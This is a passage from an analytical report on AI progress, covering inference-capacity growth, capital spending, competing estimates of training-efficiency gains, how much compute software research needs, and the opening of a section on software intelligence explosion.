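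Other ways of measuring inference capacity give lower growth. Epoch AI's May 2026 calculation put it at 3.4-fold a year, the same as for arithmetic. That calculation used arithmetic and memory speed but didn't separately model communication between chips. It also assumed a fixed model and different kinds of request, so it doesn't directly contradict the 4.6-fold figure. But the 4.6-fold figure covers a single year and one type of work, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a long-term trend.

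If Li's figures are right, counting only FLOP overstates software's contribution. An analyst who sees agents' output grow 4.6-fold and computing power 2.6-fold might credit software with the remaining factor of 1.8, which actually came from better memory and faster connections. Analysts could make the same mistake with reinforcement learning, which also relies on inference.

### Paying for it

Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The largest cloud and internet companies pay for most of it. Stewart notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that their capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter of 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash coming in from their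 businesses. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate.

Whether investors will keep providing the money is uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that spending might not keep growing rapidly after that year. Campbell Hutcheson, also at Epoch AI, concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. A large site takes about two years to build, so a loss of investor confidence in late 2026 would probably affect capacity most in 2028 and later.

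Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow fourfold a year only if the world's grows nearly as fast. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029, which is 6 to 7 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

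Slower spending wouldn't immediately stop computing power from growing. When sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60 percent of all computing power. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at the current rate, the total would still grow by about 90 percent in the first year and 70 percent in the second, before subtracting retired chips.

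## How fast training becomes more efficient

Analysts can estimate growth in computing power from chip sales, satellite images and company accounts. There are no comparable records for training efficiency, so researchers infer it from each model's training compute, test scores and release date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. In AI, researchers attribute to software any improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain. That includes the effects of better data, but also those of unrecorded compute and training aimed at particular tests.

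In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho sorts the studies into two kinds, which he calls "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

### Both methods on a small example

The first method picks a score and follows the cheapest model that reaches it. With F for the smallest training compute that has reached the score so far, and t for time in years, it fits a straight line:

log₁₀ F = a − g × t

Each year divides the compute needed by 10^g. The second method uses models with many different scores and fits one equation to all of them:

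score = a + k × log₁₀ F + c × t

Here F is each model's own training compute, k is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and c is the number gained from a year of better software at constant compute. A year of software progress adds as many points as multiplying compute by 10^(c/k).

Take five invented models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
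| A | January 2023 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| B | January 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 50 |
| C | January 2024 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 55 |
| D | January 2024 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 50 |
| E | January 2025 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 50 |

The first method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed score, in this example 50. The model that reached this score with the least compute was first B, then D, then E, and the base-10 logarithms of their compute are 25, 24.5 and 24. The line through these points falls by 0.5 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year.

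The second method first compares A with B, which came out at the same time. Ten times the compute added 10 points, so k is 10. B and C used the same compute a year apart, and C scored 5 points more, so c is 5. The yearly gain is 10^(5/10), again 3.2-fold. Real models never fit this exactly, so researchers use a computer to find the values of k and c that fit all the models best.

A wastefully trained early model can inflate the first method's estimate. If B's developer had used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get the same score, the line would fall by 0.8 a year and the estimate would double to 6.3-fold, even though training methods had not improved any faster.

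The second method has trouble when compute and software improve together. Suppose the only data were the largest model of each year, with scores of 40, 55 and 70 and ten times more compute each time. The score rises by 15 points a year, but the data don't show how many of those points came from compute. If k is 10, software adds the other 5 points a year and efficiency grows 3.2-fold. If k is 5, software adds the other 10 and efficiency grows 100-fold. Both values of k fit the data perfectly. Real datasets are less extreme, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* lists the same problem among its limitations, because developers have tended to adopt better methods and larger runs at the same time.

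### What the studies found

That paper is the usual starting point. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English writing. Its statistical model takes the formula that relates loss to parameters (N) and training tokens (D) and lets both go further each year:

L = A/(N × e^(nt))^α + B/(D × e^(dt))^β

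The rates n and d measure how quickly better methods increase what a model gains from each parameter and each training token. Since training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (N × D), efficiency grows at the rate n + d. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the 2.7 to 3.

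The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. But Ho's review, using updated data, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 for his own 2024 paper. That paper's estimate also covers only the years up to 2023 and leaves out post-training, so it is better evidence about the past than about current models.

Ho and colleagues used the capability scale described earlier, on which capability equals k × log F + b. They took k from the three Llama families and worked out b for every other model with known compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by the average k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a sixfold yearly gain. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, though the intervals are wide even with k taken from a single family:

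| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from extra compute, and they trust that estimate less, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Fitting compute and release date together across all the models gave 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. Following the models that used the least training compute within narrow bands of capability gave a median of 10-fold, with single bands ranging from 2 to 400. Estimating k from all the models while ignoring release dates gave 2.7-fold, which is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so an estimate that ignores the dates attributes some of the software's effect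 to compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced test scores with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Their formula is

software growth = (horizon growth ÷ e) − compute growth

with all growth rates in natural logarithms. The number e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. They put it at about 0.45, based on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

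From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the growth rate of effective compute. If physical compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it accounts for 1.50 of this, and the remaining 1.12 corresponds to about threefold annual growth in efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues used compute data for the models METR had tested and got 3.5-fold, with an interval of 2 to 37. Ho's review rounds this to 3. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes gains from post-training, but it relies on only two model families for e.

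The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, who in 2025 applied the first method to models released since 2023. He took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks, set thresholds every five points, and fitted a line to the models that reached each threshold with the least training compute. At the median threshold, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A mean that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most came to 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. He judged the overall rate to be 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

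As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, performed better and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That 11-fold reduction in training compute is equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year. However, this is only one pair of models, and the newer one writes out long chains of reasoning, using about seven times as many tokens on the same tests.

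| Study | Models | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012 to 2023 | Statistical | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | Statistical, k from Llama | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | Statistical, all models | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | Cheapest models | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |
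| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | Statistical, time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Scher | 2023 to 2025 | Cheapest models | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 |

Comparisons between similar models mostly give estimates at the lower end. Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two models used about the same training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This suggests that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's older models. A forum post, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, finds gains of roughly 1- to 10-fold a year among Qwen models trained with equal compute, with higher rates over longer periods.

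People at AI companies know how much compute their models used, but they have published only rough guesses of how fast training is becoming more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year. Anthropic's safety policy puts post-training gains alone at threefold, without giving reasons.

In February 2026 Ho's own best guess was that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He doesn't derive this from a formula, and he admits that it might change from one day to the next. It is about equal to the threefold estimate for pre-training multiplied by Anthropic's threefold estimate for post-training. As of November, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's page collecting its work on the subject, listed no newer overall estimate.

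Ho also points out that his guess of tenfold a year looks strange over a longer period. It implies that training became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of this gain came from better data and from methods that save more compute at larger scale, but he isn't sure that these are enough to explain all of it.

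The uncertainty matters for anyone who plans around a fixed amount of compute. *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for policymakers. The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 25 months at the low end of that range and in less than seven months at the high end.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wanted to measure catch-up progress, so he counted every model that matched an earlier score, including distilled ones. He argues that a developer trying to catch up will use existing models to train new ones, so an estimate of catch-up should include that help. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how compute and software combine at the frontier, so they tried to exclude distilled models. Including them only lowered the estimate from sixfold to fivefold. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so both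 versions of the dataset probably contain some distilled models.

Even at the frontier, the rate depends on which models are counted. The sixfold figure tracks the most capable models of their time, which may lead simply because they were trained on the most chips. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b, meaning those that got the most from their compute, they found a ninefold gain per year, with estimates from 3 to 40.

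Developers of closed models rarely say how much compute they used, so the data often lack the models that matter most. OpenAI's o1 probably reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and may have used less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for o1 and so started a line with Grok 3 instead.

Small datasets can also make accidents of release timing look like trends. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used around a fifth of the compute and performed about as well, which shows that OpenAI was using compute more efficiently than xAI at the time. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply a 5¹²-fold gain, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho and colleagues give this as an example of what the method can produce if nobody checks the data.

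A critic of Scher's analysis objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove his result. Meta and xAI had apparently made up for weak methods by using enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model would look much more efficient by comparison. The critic suggested measuring progress relative to models like these separately from progress relative to the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

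Scher reran the analysis in reply, leaving out the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Gains were also 16- to 26-fold at several thresholds that neither model affected. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought it a bad sign that one or two models could move the mean so much.

Scher's reply is convincing for the median, which is the better figure to use. It is still unclear whether 16-fold is a good measure of software progress, because newer models may also owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests or to longer reasoning. Despite their argument, Scher and the critic had fairly similar expectations. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold in the following year, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

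The statistical method usually assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and can bias the result in either direction. For example, if the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, comparing large and small models from the same year attributes some of the effect of better software to compute. The estimate of k is then too high, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low. The bias reverses if companies with less compute have better methods. Ho concedes that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated, which he calls potentially devastating.

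Leaving out post-training can make an estimate of software progress too low or too high. The 2024 paper leaves out both the gains from post-training and the compute it uses, so it misses a large part of recent software progress. The newer studies use test scores that include the gains but usually count only pre-training compute, which overstates software progress.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of recorded training compute makes software progress look faster than it is. Suppose that matching a new model with the old methods would take 50 times the compute used to train an older model. If the new model's recorded compute is 5 times the older model's, software appears to have improved 10-fold. If reinforcement learning doubled the new model's training compute and nobody recorded it, compute actually rose 10-fold and software improved only 5-fold. Scher thinks post-training used less than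 a tenth as much compute as pre-training for nearly all the models he studied, which would make the error small. But he names Grok 4 as an exception, and the error grows as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more inference compute to get their scores, and none of these studies counts it.

**Benchmark tuning.** Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on popular tests by comparing results on tests for which leading developers publish scores with results on other tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference of less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison used only 19 tests. This is some evidence that tuning doesn't explain most of the measured progress, but the comparison can't detect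 training that raises scores on both kinds of test without improving performance in real work.

The rate of improvement also differs greatly between skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. The curve still described the newer models well on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

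If software made all training ten times more efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given score should fall by a factor of ten each year on every test. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress at fixed compute has been much more uneven, and that a study's estimate of efficiency gains depends heavily on how much mathematics its tests contain.

GovAI averaged four estimates to get a single rate for its model of automated research, giving half the weight to one based on falling inference prices. The result was about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This is well below Ho's guess, partly because GovAI wanted the efficiency gains in running models on tasks they can already do, and partly because one of its four estimates counts only methods that help equally at every scale.

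### Dividing the growth between software and compute

The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because developers spent more. If software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Software's share of that growth in logarithms is

ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 5) = 1.10 ÷ 2.71 = 41 percent

At Ho's guess of tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and software's share is 59 percent. The share changes slowly even when the rate changes a lot:

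| Yearly software gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 30 percent |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41 percent |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53 percent |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59 percent |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 71 percent |

The two routes contribute equally when software also improves fivefold a year, a rate well within the uncertainty. Scher's 16- and 60-fold figures shouldn't be used in this calculation, because a model that reaches an old score with less compute, perhaps with help from a stronger model, doesn't raise the frontier by the same factor.

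*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth into three factors: 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from increased investment and threefold from algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply 45 percent of the growth, investment 38 percent and better hardware 17 percent. Software is the largest of the three even on a cautious estimate, although investment and better hardware together contribute more.

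GovAI uses a figure of 46 percent for software's share of the growth in time horizons. This figure comes from the same arithmetic, so it isn't independent support for an almost even split. GovAI took the software growth rate of 1.27 from Whitfill and colleagues, added a rate of 1.50 for the 4.5-fold growth in training compute, and divided 1.27 by the total of 2.77. The confidence interval from Whitfill and colleagues gives a range of 31 to 71 percent for software's share.

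GovAI's two cross-checks use a similar method. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives software's share of progress as 52 percent, since software added 0.30 units a year and compute added 0.27. The 2024 estimate for pre-training gives a share of 40 percent.

The 46 percent share may also be too low for recent years. Whitfill and colleagues derived their rate from horizons that doubled about every seven months, but GovAI applies the share to the period since 2023, for which METR found a doubling time of 131 days. With this faster trend and compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, the same formula gives software growth of about 16-fold a year and a share of 65 percent. This assumes horizons respond to compute as they did before, which nobody has checked for the newest models.

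Another approach is to compare models trained with roughly equal compute at different dates, which avoids having to estimate the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues did this and found that capability rose by about 0.4 units a year at the median. The frontier, where compute was also growing, rose by 0.55 units a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply that better software alone delivered almost three quarters of the frontier's progress. However, the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year across different levels of compute, and some were based on only three models. The later models could also learn from stronger ones that already existed.

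The 2024 paper, by contrast, credits compute with 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in predicting text. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Scaling up models and data accounts for 67 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to an early Transformer in 2018, and 93 percent from that Transformer to GPT-3. The share probably rose mainly because developers were increasing compute unusually fast in those years, so software could have kept improving at the same speed while its share shrank.

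All of these splits treat software and compute as separate factors, which is only partly true if many methods save more in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would then eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. A 50 percent share for software therefore doesn't mean that progress would continue at half speed on a fixed stock of chips.

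## How much computing power software research needs

Software research also uses chips. Some methods are worth using only in large training runs, but researchers may still be able to find them with little compute, because a method that helps most in huge runs may give a small, measurable benefit in a tiny one. Researchers may also need hundreds of failed experiments to find a method that helps at every size. If compute for experiments limits progress, a company with a fixed stock of chips gains little by adding researchers, whether people or AI systems.

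Companies spend heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two Chinese developers, the share was 12.3 percent of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6 percent of $141 million for MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

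A company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo models. Without that estimate, the share is about 12 percent. The spending shows that companies think experiments are worth paying for, but not how much slower they would progress with fewer.

### What past innovations took to develop

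*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. Barnett included only methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they built on. For each method, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the total speed of the researchers' hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

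| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (spreads the memory needed for training across many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (computes attention with less memory traffic) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

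Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no FLOP. Most of these nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns. For the other 27, the FLOP behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Across the catalogue, the speed of the hardware researchers used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chips' performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year over a similar period, so researchers were also spending more.

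Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations a strict cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half. So would a cap of eight H100s, although only 23 of the innovations have hardware figures. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

That conclusion looks weaker for recent innovations. All eight innovations in the catalogue from 2024 took more compute than training GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), and seven took over 30 times as much. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and he accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

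The catalogue may also understate or overstate how much compute research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use less compute. If compute were scarce, they could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer contributed far more than any other innovation, yet its paper used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla paper used about 2,600 times as much compute for a much smaller gain.

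### Whether the biggest advances need big experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent advances from compute-dependent ones, which help at large scale but do little, or even harm, in small runs. From published results, they estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The estimate is only about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary position embeddings (a way of representing word order), which are compute-independent.

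They then trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each, with and without various methods. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. When a modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the lowest loss the modified model reached.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
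|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues see the pattern they expected, since the compute-dependent methods clearly harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. But the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, although their name implies that the gain shouldn't depend on scale.

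Some of the results also conflict with one another. At the larger model size, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the plain model within the same 50,000 steps. By the paper's formula, their gains should then be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96.

Even with consistent numbers, this would be a weak test of whether large advances depend on compute. The experiment used only Transformers, so it couldn't measure the Transformer's advantage over other architectures, and the team didn't test mixture-of-experts. It also measured only training, so it missed the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is faster inference through a smaller KV cache. The inventor of multi-query attention reported roughly 12-fold faster decoding and almost no change in training speed.

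Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, went further in a guest post for Epoch AI, writing that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But the early experiments behind several of them seem to have needed little. A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do all the training in the original Transformer paper in a little over a day. Mixture-of-experts worked in fairly small models before anyone used it in huge ones, and the first tests of multi-query attention were mostly on small models. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that researchers may first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. Later versions took more compute. Barnett's catalogue lists DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

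How much compute software research needs depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large runs. If a method's gain grows steadily with compute, researchers can measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute, but it was predicting how a single training recipe would scale. Choosing between two similar recipes takes more precision, because a small error in either trend grows as it is extrapolated further.

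Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that researchers don't need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so fewer experiments of that size are possible now than ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers can get.

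Barnett's figures fit both arguments. The compute used to develop a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold. Experiments therefore shrank relative to the largest training runs. Researchers apparently don't need to experiment at frontier scale, though they may need larger experiments each year.

### How fixed compute can cap the speed of research

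Economists describe the same problem with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Davidson uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, including the work of AI systems. All three equal 1 at today's levels. Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, to 0.5. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and adding labour alone can speed up progress only up to a limit.

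Take ρ = −0.2 and hold compute at 1:

- With 10 times the labour, progress is 2.8 times as fast.
- With 1,000 times the labour, it is 10 times as fast.
- With a million times the labour, it is 24 times as fast.
- With unlimited labour, L^(−0.2) falls to zero. This leaves Y = 0.5^(−5) = 32.

So even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only about 30 times faster than today. The ceiling is proportional to compute, so twice the chips would raise it to 64. It is also very sensitive to ρ:

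| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ) | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 6.

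Davidson gives several reasons why AI research may be less constrained than a factory. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over changes of a thousandfold or more. The studies also count extra workers, while AI systems could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

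He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This helps only if those experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, and the same software improvements advance the frontier, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

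Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this mostly on his judgement that a ceiling below 30 is implausible, which he reached by thinking through what unlimited researchers could do and discussing it with people in the field. He also says that the choice of ρ within this range matters little early on. This is only roughly true, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0.

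### Estimates from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The equation is

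ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. With σ at 2, companies use four times as much compute per researcher, and with σ at 0.5 they use only 1.4 times as much.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn the same amount. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaced compute with the number of experiments close in size to the company's own training runs. That estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without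 extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates of σ, but if the ratio varied, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because fixing the ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run, which is what the second version is meant to capture. All the remaining variation comes from staff numbers, prices and training compute.

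The ratio probably did vary. Based on the shares in Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, Z.ai seven times and MiniMax three times. The rest of the data is rough too, because the staff numbers include people who don't do research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The first estimate also varies with the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in a different way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the value that separates a ceiling from no ceiling. Using data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. The second version gave estimates near or below zero in every check.

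Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. Meanwhile, forecasters have had to choose an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to software progress in their forecast of time horizons, while GovAI's model of automated research omits limits on experiment compute.

### Evidence that could settle it

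A direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this but notes that it would be expensive. AI agents could stand in for human researchers at lower cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

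Small changes in labour or compute wouldn't reveal much about ρ, however. In Davidson's formula, doubling labour speeds up progress 1.33-fold if ρ is −1 and 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, a difference too small for any survey to detect. A severe cut in compute would better distinguish between these values of ρ. With a hundredth of the compute and the same researchers, progress would run at 2 percent of its normal pace if ρ is −1, 6 percent if it is −0.2, and 10 percent if it is 0.

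Researchers have begun to build tools for running such tests with AI agents. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an agent draws on one budget for data, training and evaluation. Experimenters can change the budget and keep everything else the same to measure how results depend on resources. In *TasteVal* (2026), one agent chooses experiments and interprets the results while another writes and runs the code, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours on a single H100.

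Current agents may be poor stand-ins for human researchers, though. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five agents a fixed amount of compute to divide among experiments of different sizes, and they struggled to choose informative ones. A team that chooses its experiments poorly will appear to need more compute than a skilled team would.

US export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but they don't provide a clean test of how much compute software research needs. DeepSeek developed its compact form of attention under those limits, yet the experiments took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 80 times GPT-2's training compute. DeepSeek could also learn from research by companies with more chips.

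The other useful evidence would be a record of how methods chosen in small experiments perform in large runs. Researchers would have to write down the gain they expect at each larger size before running the test, and report the failures too. Barnett's catalogue can't show how often small experiments mislead, because it contains only methods that developers adopted.

Past results may also overstate research's need for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have favoured methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were permanently limited, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do. A short experiment with restricted compute could fail to show this change.

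Few organisations other than the largest developers can afford to test methods at frontier scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that these developers publish what they spend on experiments, by research area and over time. This would at least replace the fixed one-third ratio with real data.

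## Whether either route can speed itself up

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind better software, so its pace depended on how many researchers companies could hire. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also enlarges or strengthens the research workforce, and progress could keep accelerating without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Hardware has feedback loops too, in which AI systems design better chips or help make more of them, but each round takes much longer.

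### How the software loop works

1. AI researchers find a method that makes models more efficient.
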